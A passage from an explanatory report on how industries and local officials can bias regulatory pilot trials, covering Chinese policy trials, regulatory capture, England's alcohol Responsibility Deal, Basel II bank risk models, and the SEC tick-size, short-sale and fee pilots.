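Wang and Yang tested whether ministries allow for all this when they judge a trial, using changes that improved a site's results but had nothing to do with the policy. Counties earn money when developers convert farmland, and this income depends on national interest rates and on how easy the local terrain is to build on. If a trial county's land income doubled in a year for these reasons, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a new local leader with much stronger career incentives took over during a trial, the chance of national adoption rose by about seven percentage points. The ministries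 seem to have credited the policies with results that came from extra land income and more ambitious leaders.

When policies went national, their average effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the places that joined only then than at the trial sites. Extra effort at the trial sites can't explain the whole gap, because those sites were also richer, and ministries chose policies that had done well, some of them through luck that would not have lasted.

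The choice of sites can hide who loses from a reform. When one reform gave counties more control over their budgets, the first to join were relatively rich, and they grew faster afterwards. Poorer counties joined later and did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect on growth if it had covered every county.

The study covers only trials that the central government had already endorsed, and it does not address whether China would have done better without trials. It shows that the trials' results were biased, but trials could still be far better than guesswork. A revised version with the same main conclusions appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Wang and Yang 2025).

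### Officials and companies

Like local officials in China, companies in a pilot have their own reasons to care about the outcome, decide how much money and attention the trial gets, and know more about local conditions than the authority that will judge the results. The Chinese evidence therefore makes it more plausible that companies put extra effort into pilots, though it does not show how often they do.

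A company has more reason for restraint than an official, however. An official gains from running a trial that succeeds, whatever the policy turns out to do later, and may have moved to a better job by the time it fails elsewhere. A company gains from the content of the rule and has to comply with it for years, so it would be foolish to spend heavily to win a rule it could not afford to follow. It also spends its own money rather than public funds.

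Officials compete for promotion. Wang and Yang found that the more ambitious ones wrote local plans that differed more from their peers' plans, perhaps to stand out. Companies in a pilot usually share an interest in the same rule, so they have more reason to coordinate than officials do.

For a regulator, the most important difference from the Chinese trials is that the error can go in either direction. Chinese officials nearly always wanted their trials to succeed, so a ministry could have adjusted all the results downward. Companies may want a rule to pass or to fail, and if they were trying to make it fail, adjusting every good result downward would increase the error. The regulator has to find out what the companies wanted, and their public positions are a reasonable guide. The American nuclear industry had proposed the new oversight system itself, so if its companies behaved strategically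 in the 1999 pilot, they probably made the system look better than it was.

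## How an industry can shape the evidence as well as the rule

A company that tries harder during a pilot changes only its own results. An industry can also influence the regulator's decisions about the trial, such as what to measure and when to stop. Those decisions can distort the evidence even if every company behaves normally and reports honestly. Critics often call this regulatory capture, which is much harder to prove than to allege.

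### What capture is and how to prove it

The best-known statement of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. Many later researchers looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that its makers had intended the gain.

In 1992, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large companies had stopped asking for changes to an American workplace standard on cotton dust once they had met it. He concluded that they valued the standard because the cost of meeting it would deter newcomers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this inference too quick. They argue that the standard could also have survived through inertia, because the American political system makes any change difficult, or because the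 public supported it.

Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is stricter. It requires that regulation turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what policy would have served the public, and show that the real one kept departing from it in the industry's favour and that the industry intended this and worked for it.

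People disagree about what serves the public, so the definition needs a standard for judging it. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works where a law has clear aims, but it helps less where a voluntary scheme has no law behind it or where the industry successfully lobbied over the law itself.

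Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, compare a rule's benefits B with its costs K and with C, the amount by which capture reduces the benefits or adds to the costs. In the simplest version, the captured rule is still worth having if

B − K − C > 0

Suppose a safety rule would bring benefits of 100 million a year at a cost of 40 million. If lobbying weakens the rule and removes 30 million of the benefits, the rule still has a net benefit of 30 million. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If lobbying removes 80 million of the benefits, the rule causes a net loss of 20 million. This is strong capture, and repealing the rule would be better than leaving it as it is. They think that most American agencies suffer at most from weak capture.

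To tell the two apart, somebody has to estimate what the rule achieves, which a pilot or an evaluation is meant to do. An industry that has influenced both the rule and the evaluation can make C look like zero.

### Telling capture from reliance on experts

Regulators often favour an industry for innocent reasons. Moss and Carpenter summarise a theoretical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which only the companies in a complex industry have the specialised information the regulator needs. A regulator trying to serve the public then tends to make decisions that suit the companies, though the public may still be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

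Mistakes that consistently favour an industry don't by themselves show that it has captured its regulator. Companies have more reason to report that a safeguard is expensive than that it is cheap, as the negotiated EPA rules suggest, so an honest regulator that depends on their information will also tend to err in their favour. How the regulator and the industry behave is better evidence of capture.

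| What to look at | Honest reliance | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence contradicts the companies | The regulator changes its view | The regulator disregards the evidence |
| The regulator could check a company's figure cheaply | It checks | It accepts the figure |
| Somebody proposes a measure the companies dislike | The companies argue against it | The companies work to keep it off the agenda |
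| Other regulators have better information | They reach similar decisions | They reach stricter decisions |

None of these signs is conclusive. A regulator may fail to check a figure because it is short of staff. The legal scholar James Kwak also describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the industry's worldview so fully that they sincerely believe advancing its agenda serves the public. Such officials would disregard contrary evidence in good faith.

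Poor evidence isn't by itself a sign of capture either. In the American chicken pilot, the managers of two large plants proposed a design with a control group, and the agency rejected it.

### Five decisions that affect the evidence

A regulator that tests a rule has to decide:

1. whether to run a trial at all
2. which outcome counts
3. what to compare the rule with
4. who holds the data
5. when the trial ends.

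An industry can influence each decision without any company reporting a false figure. Suppose factories have six accidents a year under the old rule, five under a rule that the industry proposes and three under a stricter one that it opposes. A pilot that compares the old rule with the industry's will correctly find an improvement. If the industry has persuaded the regulator not to test the stricter rule, nobody will learn that it would have prevented three times as many accidents. The choice of outcome can have a similar effect. A trial that counts how many factories have a written safety plan may succeed even if the plans prevent no accidents.

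Regulators often don't evaluate their rules at all. A 2024 GAO review found that independent financial regulators in the United States had carried out few reviews of their existing rules (cited in Federal Reserve, 2025). A company that benefits from a weak rule gains from this neglect without doing anything.

### Pilots that teach little

An industry can also gain from an unnecessary trial. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019) explains why regulators and companies sometimes call for such trials. The Roundtable, a group of senior finance scholars, publishes a statement only if at least two-thirds of the members at its meeting agree.

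One of its examples is a two-year trial by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC raised the minimum difference between quoted prices for some companies' shares from one cent to five cents. Supporters hoped that this would lead more financial analysts to study these companies. It did not, and it made trading substantially more expensive for investors.

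The Roundtable argues that existing data could have shown most of this at little cost. A five-cent price step is 0.1% of the price of a $50 share, and a one-cent step is 0.1% of the price of a $10 share, so researchers could have compared trading in shares at those two prices. US stock markets' cuts to the price step in 1997 and 2001 provided more evidence. Critics of the trial had expected to learn little from it, and its main new result concerned a trading practice unrelated to analysts.

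A regulator that already understands a rule may still want a trial like this to convince a sceptical public. Researchers and consultants may want the work. Companies can use a trial to promote a policy they like, or to block or postpone one they oppose. If a rule would cost an industry 50 million a year, delaying it for a two-year pilot saves the industry 100 million, whatever the pilot finds.

In the bond market, a proposed trial would itself have given companies what they wanted. American bond dealers have to report their trades to a system that publishes the prices. Large dealers complained that others could use this information to trade ahead of them, and an SEC advisory committee recommended a two-day delay in publishing the largest trades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees the dealers, proposed a one-year pilot. The system had been introduced in stages in the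 early 2000s, and several studies of that rollout had found that publishing prices reduced customers' costs. The Roundtable therefore expected the pilot to add little new knowledge. The dealers, however, would have had a year of the secrecy they had asked for on the bonds under the delay.

The Roundtable's members have interests too. Its executive director, Larry Harris, had co-written one of the studies of bond prices, and scholars who work with existing data may undervalue new trials. The statement also concedes that predictable trials can be useful. The trial that relaxed the limits on short selling had unsurprising results, but they eased public worries and helped the SEC repeal the limits. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) repeats the case for caution and adds that selection bias can be serious.

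Industries do not always want trials. In 2019 a court challenge held up a proposed SEC pilot on the fees that exchanges charge. A company that expects the evidence to go against it has reason to oppose a useful pilot, and just as much reason to support one that would reveal little.

The Roundtable recommends that a regulator publish the proposed rule and the pilot in a single document that explains which results would lead to which decisions and why other methods would be inadequate. The regulator should also fix its analysis plan in advance and share the data with outside researchers. If no possible result would change the decision, writing the document would make that obvious.

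### Trials that create their own defenders

A trial can also last too long. The economist Scott Wallsten argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* that temporary schemes create interest groups faster than evidence. Companies invest, hire staff and build businesses around the new arrangement within months, while useful data takes years to collect. By the time anyone can judge the scheme, ending it would hurt an organised group that did not exist when it began, and people argue about how to continue it.

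Wallsten's main case is a band of radio frequencies that the US military and other federal users share with companies. The federal users have priority, companies that bought licences at auction come next, and anyone else may use what is left. Mobile phone companies wanted long, renewable licences, while cable companies supported small, local networks. Members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, called the scheme an experiment, and one said the Commission could change the scheme if it didn't work well.

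In 2018 the Commission adopted larger licence areas and longer licence terms. Critics said this favoured the mobile phone companies, and Wallsten attributes the change to bargaining between interest groups rather than to any result of the experiment. More than a decade after the scheme began, sharing has proved technically workable and has caused the federal users very little interference. But at a discussion in February 2026, the different sides still disagreed about how to measure success, and companies that had invested under the existing rules were warning the Commission not to change them.

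One case cannot show how common this is, and Wallsten gives counterexamples. Texas ended a trial of combined health coverage in December 2025 after arranging other coverage for its members. The US patent office let a pilot expire in December 2024, but only after repeatedly extending it since 2013. Wallsten thinks trials are easier to end when few people depend on them or when the plan for ending them includes an alternative for those who do.

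Short trials would give companies less time to build up such interests, but Chemla and Hennessy recommended long ones so that companies would behave more realistically. A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing a long, fixed term and announcing it at the start, along with the results that would justify continuing and what will happen to participants otherwise. Agreeing on those results in advance is hard. Wallsten points out that supporters and opponents often accept an experiment because they have not agreed on what success means.

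### England's deal with the drinks industry

The Public Health Responsibility Deal shows how the choice of outcome, comparison and data can leave a government with almost no evidence. The Department of Health launched it in England in March 2011. Companies, charities and public bodies made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and 753 organisations had signed at least one by January 2015.

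The plan came from a commission that Andrew Lansley set up in 2008, when he was the Conservative opposition's health spokesman. An executive of the consumer goods company Unilever chaired it, and the company provided its offices and secretariat. For *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* (2019), Hawkins and McCambridge interviewed 26 officials, politicians, campaigners and academics about what followed. One health campaigner recalled that the government and the alcohol industry had already settled the framework of pledges by the time health groups were invited.

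The alcohol pledges covered labelling, under-age sales, advertising, education and the strength of drinks, but not price. International research strongly supports raising prices to reduce the harm from alcohol, and Scotland was planning a minimum price per unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). Health groups that raised the idea were told that it lay outside the Department's remit. Six bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, refused to sign the alcohol pledges because of the industry's conflict of interest, the weak measures and the lack of any clear way to enforce them.

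#### Would the companies have acted anyway?

The Department paid an independent unit at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine to evaluate the deal. The deal covered the whole country and left no obvious comparison group, so Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, tried to judge whether the deal could have brought about each action. Evaluators call this additionality.

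They examined four of the alcohol pledges: labelling (92 signatories), under-age sales (63), advertising (92) and reducing the amount of alcohol sold (32). The Department asked each signatory for a delivery plan saying what it would do, and published the plans it received. Four researchers assessed the plans, first separately and then in pairs, and consulted a third person when a pair could not agree. A plan to take 30 million units off the market by developing weaker drinks, for example, would count as a result of the deal. If a company was partway to a labelling target and promised to reach it, that would count as a possible result. If a company said it had followed the labelling standard since 2007, that did not count as a result of the deal. Plans that were missing or too vague to judge had separate codes.

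| Researchers' judgement | Number of actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The deal probably brought it about | 49 | 11% |
| The deal may have brought it about | 104 | 24% |
| Already done, already under way or unrelated to the deal | 279 | 65% |
| Total | 432 | 100% |

The deal caused at most about a third of all the actions, even counting the doubtful cases, probably because many pledges repeated older commitments. The industry had agreed on labels with the government in 2007 and had largely carried out that agreement by 2011. Schemes for checking young customers' ages were also well established. The pledge to sell less alcohol did best, with 36% of actions probably due to the deal and 43% possibly due to it.

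These judgements are a substitute for a real counterfactual, and they could give the deal too much credit or too little. The researchers took the companies' plans at face value, which favoured the deal. But a company that changed its labels in 2010 because it saw the deal coming would count as having acted anyway. They checked 27 of the plans they had judged were not due to the deal against the companies' later progress reports, and found only one they might have coded differently. That check could catch cases where they had given the deal too little credit, but not too much. They also counted actions, though an action by a large brewer matters far more than one by a small shop.

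#### What the companies reported

Of the 93 plans that may have led to action that would not otherwise have happened, 92% had a progress report in 2013 and 75% had one in 2014. Only 44% of the 2013 reports included figures that showed progress. One in seven of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word.

The reporting requirements had become weaker. In April 2012 the form for the labelling pledge had eight numerical questions about progress and two about present and future plans. A year later companies only had to describe their progress. Knai and colleagues do not say who wanted the change, but they cite a separate study of the deal's calorie pledge, which found that numerical measures had disappeared during consultations about monitoring.

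The best-known promise came in March 2012, when 33 drinks producers and retailers pledged to remove a billion units a year from the market by December 2015. Some companies reported their reductions as a total, others per year and others per week, so the researchers could not add them up. Many of the companies were launching and promoting new, weaker drinks instead of reducing the strength of existing ones. Consumption falls if a customer drinks a new weak beer in place of a strong one, but it rises if the customer drinks both, even though the company has kept its promise.

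The evaluation's companion study reviewed research on whether the promised measures work. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* (2015), three-quarters of the pledges aimed to give consumers information and choice, which has limited effect on drinking.

#### The threat to leave, and the industry's reply

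On the day the companies announced the billion-unit pledge, the government published an alcohol strategy that promised a minimum price in England. It dropped the plan in the summer of 2013. *Is the billion unit pledge just window dressing?* (Gornall, 2014) reported new evidence that the industry had threatened to withdraw from the deal unless it got its way on pricing. After the government abandoned minimum pricing, the remaining health bodies resigned, except for two charities with financial ties to the alcohol industry. The alcohol network closed in 2015.

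The Portman Group, which runs the drinks industry's own code on marketing, attacked the evaluation. It said the researchers had a record of campaigning against voluntary agreements, had ignored official data on what the deal had achieved and were undermining work to improve public health. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues denied this in *Knai and colleagues' response to comments of the Portman Group* (2015). They had earlier studied voluntary agreements and concluded that, to succeed, these need clear, measurable targets that go beyond business as usual, and penalties for failure. They also said they had systematically examined the data the companies had supplied.

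They pointed to researchers in Sheffield who had found the interim evaluation of the billion units flawed. Official figures showed a fall in units sold, but this could not settle the argument because sales might have fallen without the deal.

This may have been capture. The government had promised a minimum price, so its own strategy can serve as the measure of the public interest, and the reported threat would be evidence of the industry's intent and action. But a threat does not prove that ministers changed their minds because of it. The Conservatives had favoured partnership with business since before they took office, and one official told Hawkins and McCambridge that ministers of both main parties turned to partnership by default because it seemed easier. Another argued that without the industry, government would have only regulation and less room for imagination. Hawkins and McCambridge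 interviewed nobody from the industry, and their interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier.

Capture is therefore plausible but unproven. The damage to the evidence is much clearer, whatever anyone's motives were. The companies chose their actions from a list that left out price, then described their own progress. Nobody could have learned from this whether the deal reduced drinking, or whether a minimum price would have reduced it more.

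### Banks that measured their own risk

The drinks companies' reports had little effect on what the law required of them. Under the international Basel II rules, by contrast, a bank's own estimates help determine how much capital it must have. Capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries, set the first version of these rules in 1988. It sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed weight. Because every loan in a group needed the same capital, banks had a reason to choose the riskiest, which paid the most interest. Basel II aimed to tie capital more closely to the risk of each loan. While drafting it, the Committee asked banks to calculate from their own data how much capital the proposed formulas would require, and used the results to help set the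 requirements. The final rules also allowed banks to supply the risk estimates.

GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, a commentary in the trade press, describes the idea as letting banks develop their own techniques while supervisors spot-checked them. The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The rules convert it into a risk weight, and

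capital required = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

For an unsecured loan of €100 with a default probability of 0.38%, the risk weight is about 65%, so the bank needs about €5.20 of capital. At 0.54%, the risk weight is 76% and the bank needs about €6.10. A lower estimate saves the bank money immediately, but any error in it takes years to show up.

#### The same borrower, with and without a stake

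Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones chose to use their own models, and these banks made about half of the loans.

Supervisors had to approve each model before it could affect a bank's capital, and they did so one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's capital depended on its own estimates for some loans and on fixed weights for others, and the bank reported a default probability for both. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, where the estimate affected capital at one bank but not yet at the other. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

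The estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower where they affected capital, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by about 12.5–17.5%. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. The table divides the nearly 238,000 loan observations under the new approach into four equal groups, from those the banks rated safest to the riskiest.

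| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100, using the bank's estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The error was greatest among the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76% more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the rules had used actual defaults.

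The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than their estimates implied. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new approach, compared with 7.9% on their other loans. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company, as one would expect if they were trying to save capital.

Most of the error came from new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. But for loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about one point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. So a model could do well on past loans, the evidence supervisors had when they approved it, and become less accurate once capital depended on it. A trial run using existing loans would have missed this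 even if the banks had reported honestly.

#### In defence of the models

The models ranked borrowers well by risk but set the overall level of risk too low. Models that supervisors had approved were better at identifying which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval. Banks that used the models expanded lending by about 9% relative to other banks, mainly to borrowers they rated as safe, as the reform intended. Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits of the extra lending against the reduced protection.

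The banks' default estimates that affected capital were too low in every year, including the recovery. The same banks' estimates for loans under fixed weights were close to the true rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis therefore does not seem to fully explain the low estimates, even though models built on good years will underestimate defaults in bad ones.

The error could also arise without any intention to mislead. If several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the business. It will then end up with the loans whose risk it has underestimated. This probably accounts for some of the error, though it fits poorly with the higher interest rates.

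Perhaps supervisors had made the models too rigid, because banks that overruled their models too often risked attracting the supervisors' attention. The researchers checked this by comparing two versions of the new approach, one of which let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. The gap between reported risk and actual losses was wider under the version that gave banks more freedom.

Behn and colleagues stress that their findings are not about outright fraud, and they cannot say whether the supervisors were captured or merely outmatched. Large banks gained most from the reform, which fits capture, but among the banks that used their own models, the larger ones underestimated default risk less, which is hard to square with it. The supervisors had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time and could not see the interest rates that banks charged. Later speeches by central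 bankers suggest that the problem surprised them.

The researchers detected the bias by comparing estimates that affected a bank's capital with estimates that did not. That comparison would no longer be possible once every loan had moved to the new approach. Regulators later revised the rules in Basel III, which still allows banks to use their own models but limits how far the models can reduce their required capital.

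## Random assignment and independent measurement

Companies can help write a rule without spoiling the evidence for it, as long as they don't decide who comes under the rule or how its results are measured. England's drinks companies largely controlled both, because they chose their own actions and reported their own progress. Medicare chose metropolitan areas at random for its compulsory trial, so hospitals could not decide whether they came under the rule. Two trials on the US stock market similarly chose shares at random, and in two trials in the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories lost control of the measurements.

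### A trial on every third share

From the 1930s, the New York Stock Exchange allowed short sales, in which traders sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall, only when a share's last price change had been upwards. This was meant to stop short sellers from driving a falling price down further. In 2004 the SEC decided to test whether the limit was still useful. According to *Potential pilot problems* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2019), the SEC ranked the shares in a broad index of 3,000 by trading volume and suspended the limit for every third one, 1,000 in all, from May 2005. Picking every third share is not strictly random, but it left the companies and the SEC almost no room to choose which shares were included.

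Early studies found only modest effects on the cost of trading, and in July 2007 the SEC abolished the limit for all shares. Boehmer and colleagues studied how aggressively short sellers traded and found a problem that random assignment does not solve. When the SEC lifted the limit for a third of the shares, short sellers became more aggressive in those and less aggressive in the control shares, probably because they had moved from one group to the other. Subtracting the control shares' result from the test shares' result would therefore count the drop in the control group as part of the effect of lifting the limit.

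Economists call this a spillover. The full effect on the test shares has two parts:

full effect = (test group − control group, both during the trial) + (control group during the trial − the same group if there had been no trial)

An ordinary randomised comparison measures only the first bracket, so it gives the full effect only if the second is zero. Suppose aggressive short selling rises by 3 points in the test group and falls by 2 in the control group because traders have switched to the test group. The measured gap is 5 points, but the full effect on the test group is 5 − 2 = 3 points.

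In 2007 the usual comparison would instead have understated the effect of abolishing the limit, because short sellers became more aggressive even in the 1,000 shares that had been free of it since 2005. Boehmer and colleagues suggest this happened because traders could now sell whole portfolios short at once, including shares from both groups. They accept that they cannot be certain of either mechanism.

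### Stock exchanges draft a trial

The exchanges did not help choose which shares the short-selling trial covered, but they wrote most of the plan for the next trial. In 2001 the tick, the minimum step between quoted prices, fell to one cent. Some people in the industry blamed this for a long slump in the number of small companies going public. They argued that small ticks left too little profit for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share at any time. A 2012 law required the SEC to study the matter. Its staff reached no firm conclusion and advised against simply raising the tick for small companies. But in February 2014 the House of Representatives voted 412 to 4 for a bill requiring larger ticks.

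In June 2014 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' self-regulator, to draft a plan for a trial together. They filed it two months later. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) records that fourteen commenters thought the SEC should have written a formal rule itself. Some pointed out that the exchanges were now profit-making companies and that the plan would bind their competitors.

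The competitors had good reason to worry. About a third of American share trading takes place away from the exchanges, for example inside large brokers. A broker can fill a customer's order at the best price displayed on an exchange without displaying any offer of its own. The trial was to ban this for some shares, with 13 exceptions. The ban was the SEC's idea, but the exchanges added a condition that a firm displaying a price on an exchange could fill orders at that price only on the same exchange. Opponents called the condition a subsidy that forced orders towards the exchanges. Two exchanges defended it as necessary for measuring the effects properly.

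The SEC removed the condition when it approved the plan in May 2015. It also doubled the trial's length to two years and limited it to companies worth up to $3 billion, down from the $5 billion the exchanges had proposed. Three commenters had wanted companies to be able to withdraw their shares, and three others had warned that this would skew the data. The SEC did not add that option.

The exchanges then chose at random which shares came under the new rules. They sorted 2,399 eligible shares into categories by price, trading volume and company size, and drew from each category in proportion to its size. This gave three test groups of 400 shares each, and the remaining 1,199 shares served as the control group. Although the exchanges ran the draw, they had to follow a published procedure that left them nothing to decide.

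### What the larger tick did

The trial began in October 2016. Shares in the first test group were quoted in five-cent steps but could still trade at prices in between. In the second group, most trades also had to take place at five-cent steps. The third group had the same rules as the second, plus the ban on matching displayed prices. Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018) compares each group before and during the trial, up to the end of 2017.

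| Group | Shares on offer at the best price | Gap between best buying and selling prices | Share of trading away from exchanges | Market makers' profit per share traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | +25% | +1% | +1.8 points | +9% |
| 1: five-cent quotes | +335% | +14% | +7.5 points | +45% |
| 2: five-cent quotes and trades | +369% | +14% | +6.6 points | +17% |
| 3: the same, plus the matching ban | +471% | +24% | −4.9 points | +38% |

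The second column shows the spread, which is roughly what an investor pays to buy a share and immediately sell it. The spread rose in all the test groups, and the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. The figures in the first column rose because traders who had divided their offers among five prices now had to put them all at one. A large investor may benefit from being able to trade more shares at the best price.

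Because the trial had three versions of the rule, it could test the part in which the exchanges had the largest stake. Trading moved away from the exchanges in the first two groups and towards them in the third. The shift in the third group was good for the exchanges, but readers don't have to rely on the exchanges' account of it, because a comparison with the control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

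The effect on trading costs varied widely between shares. Rindi and Werner (2019), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, used commercial trading data and estimated that the cost of a small investor's order rose by almost half on average. It more than doubled for shares whose spread had been five cents or less, about half of the test shares. For the quarter whose spread had been ten cents or more, it fell by over 10%, because a larger tick made it harder for traders to jump ahead of each other by a cent, and they became more willing to post offers. Nine commenters had asked the SEC to leave out shares with narrow spreads, since a larger tick was bound to make those more expensive to trade. Leaving them out would have saved investors some money, but it would also have made the rule look better than it would be for small companies in general.

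People still disagreed about whether the trial had succeeded. Congress had wanted market makers to earn more from small companies, and they did. Rindi and Werner concluded that the trial appeared to have delivered what Congress sought. The profits were also supposed to pay for more research on small companies, but that did not happen. Very few firms received the profits, and Rosenblatt Securities found that a single market maker earned 62% of the total. Many commenters had asked the SEC to say in advance what would count as success.

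### What the trial got wrong

The measurement was less independent than the assignment because the exchanges collected much of the data and, in December 2017, hired Rosenblatt Securities, a brokerage firm, to write the official assessment. The risk of bias was limited because the exchanges had to publish the trial's data, and outside researchers could check the main results against records of prices and trades that nobody in the trial controlled. Rindi and Werner did this and found the same pattern of higher trading costs and more shares available to trade.

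Market makers' profits were harder to check. Ten commenters opposed collecting the figures, and some objected that the exchanges, which competed with the market makers, would see them. The SEC kept the requirement but had the exchanges combine the published figures further to protect the firms' secrets. This made the figures too coarse for Rindi and Werner to test formally. A regulator could avoid this conflict between secrecy and testing by collecting sensitive figures itself and letting approved researchers see them under supervision.

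The groups also changed slightly as the trial went on. By the end of 2017, 320 shares had left, mostly because another company had bought the issuer. About 14% of the test shares and 13% of the control shares left. But 47 test shares left because their price had fallen below a dollar, and no control shares did. The test groups therefore lost some of their weakest companies while the control group kept similar ones, which would make the test shares look a little healthier than they were.

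Spillovers may have been a bigger flaw. Rindi and Werner found that spreads on control shares also widened, by 1.77 cents or 21%, in the eight weeks after the larger tick came in, although the rules for those shares had not changed. They compared these with similar shares outside the trial, whose spreads had barely changed, and concluded that the trial itself had affected the control group. Market makers may have moved their attention to the test shares, where profits were now higher, leaving less competition in the control shares.

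The usual comparison put the effect of the larger tick at 1.45 cents. If the whole change in the control group was a spillover, the formula above gives an effect on the test shares of 1.45 + 1.77 = 3.22 cents, more than twice as much. Even this estimate isn't a good forecast for a rule that covers every small company, since market makers would then have no group with a smaller tick to leave. The spillover may also have faded. Rosenblatt Securities, which covered a longer period and measured spreads as a percentage of the share price, found almost no change in the control group.

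Researchers who used the same random assignment still disagreed about some results. SEC economists Pachare and Rainer (2018) found in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?* that the market hardly reacted when the exchanges announced which shares were in the test groups. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) estimated in *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks* that prices fell by 1.75–3.2% for the test shares with small spreads, a loss of $17.5–32 million for a company worth $1 billion.

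The short-selling trial produced a similar dispute on a larger scale. After the first modest findings, later papers reported that lifting the limit had changed many other things, including how companies behaved. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these indirect effects and found minimal support for them. In *The Road to False Positives*, the same group explains that the results depended on which companies and statistical model researchers had chosen, and would have disappeared under other reasonable choices. If 20 outcomes have no connection with a rule, on average one will still pass the usual 5% test by chance, and a researcher who can also vary the sample has many more than 20 attempts. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Rigorous Policy Pilots to Improve Governance*, Adam Chilton concludes that persuading agencies to randomise does not guarantee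 that researchers will agree about what worked. Fixing the analysis plan in advance, as the Financial Economists Roundtable advised, would remove much of researchers' freedom to vary the sample and model.

### The trial that a court stopped

The SEC next tried to test the fees that exchanges charge. Most American exchanges pay a rebate to a broker who posts an offer to buy or sell, and charge a fee to whoever accepts it. Critics suspect that brokers send customers' orders wherever the rebate is highest or the fee lowest, even if another exchange would give the customer a better deal. Defenders say that rebates encourage more and better offers. According to Courthouse News, an SEC-appointed group of market experts first suggested a trial in 2017.

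The SEC adopted a trial of new fee rules in December 2018. It planned to assign 1,460 stocks at random to two test groups. In one, the maximum fee exchanges could charge would fall from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share. In the other, exchanges could not pay rebates. All other stocks would be the control group. The rules would apply to exchanges but not to competing trading venues. The exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court cancelled the trial.

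In *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the SEC because of the purpose of its experiment, and did not bar agencies from experimenting altogether. The SEC had taken no position on whether rebates did harm, and had proposed no rule to deal with them. It said it wanted to give the market a shock and learn from the reaction. The court called this an "aimless 'one-off' regulation". The law on stock exchanges lets the SEC make rules that are necessary or appropriate for the law's purposes. The court held that this did not let the SEC impose costly and unequal requirements merely to find out whether a problem existed. The SEC had conceded that the trial might raise investors' costs and harm competition.

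The decision was unanimous, but one of the three judges, Cornelia Pillard, wrote separately. According to Sherry (2020), she thought the SEC could run experimental trials without specific permission from Congress, though it had to do more to explain what the problem was and how the rule would help.

Regulators still have at least three ways to run a compulsory trial. Congress can authorise one, as it did for Medicare's payment trials. The D.C. Circuit also noted that the tick-size trial, unlike the fee trial, grew out of an instruction from Congress, although the 2012 law had asked only for a study. An agency can also identify a problem, propose a rule to solve it and try the rule out. The court repeatedly stressed that the fee trial was not a trial run of a new rule. It distinguished the fee trial from an older case in which the communications regulator had allowed a two-year test of a new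 telegram service to see whether it was a workable solution to a known problem.

The third way is to adopt a rule for everybody but phase it in, choosing at random who goes first. Kay and Migueis (2025), in *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation*, a Federal Reserve paper, recommend doing this more often. It is probably the safest of the three in court if the agency can show that the rule itself is lawful, because the agency has by then made up its mind about the problem. Kay and Migueis also warn that agencies' legal position has weakened. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The SEC lost its case even under the earlier, more generous approach.

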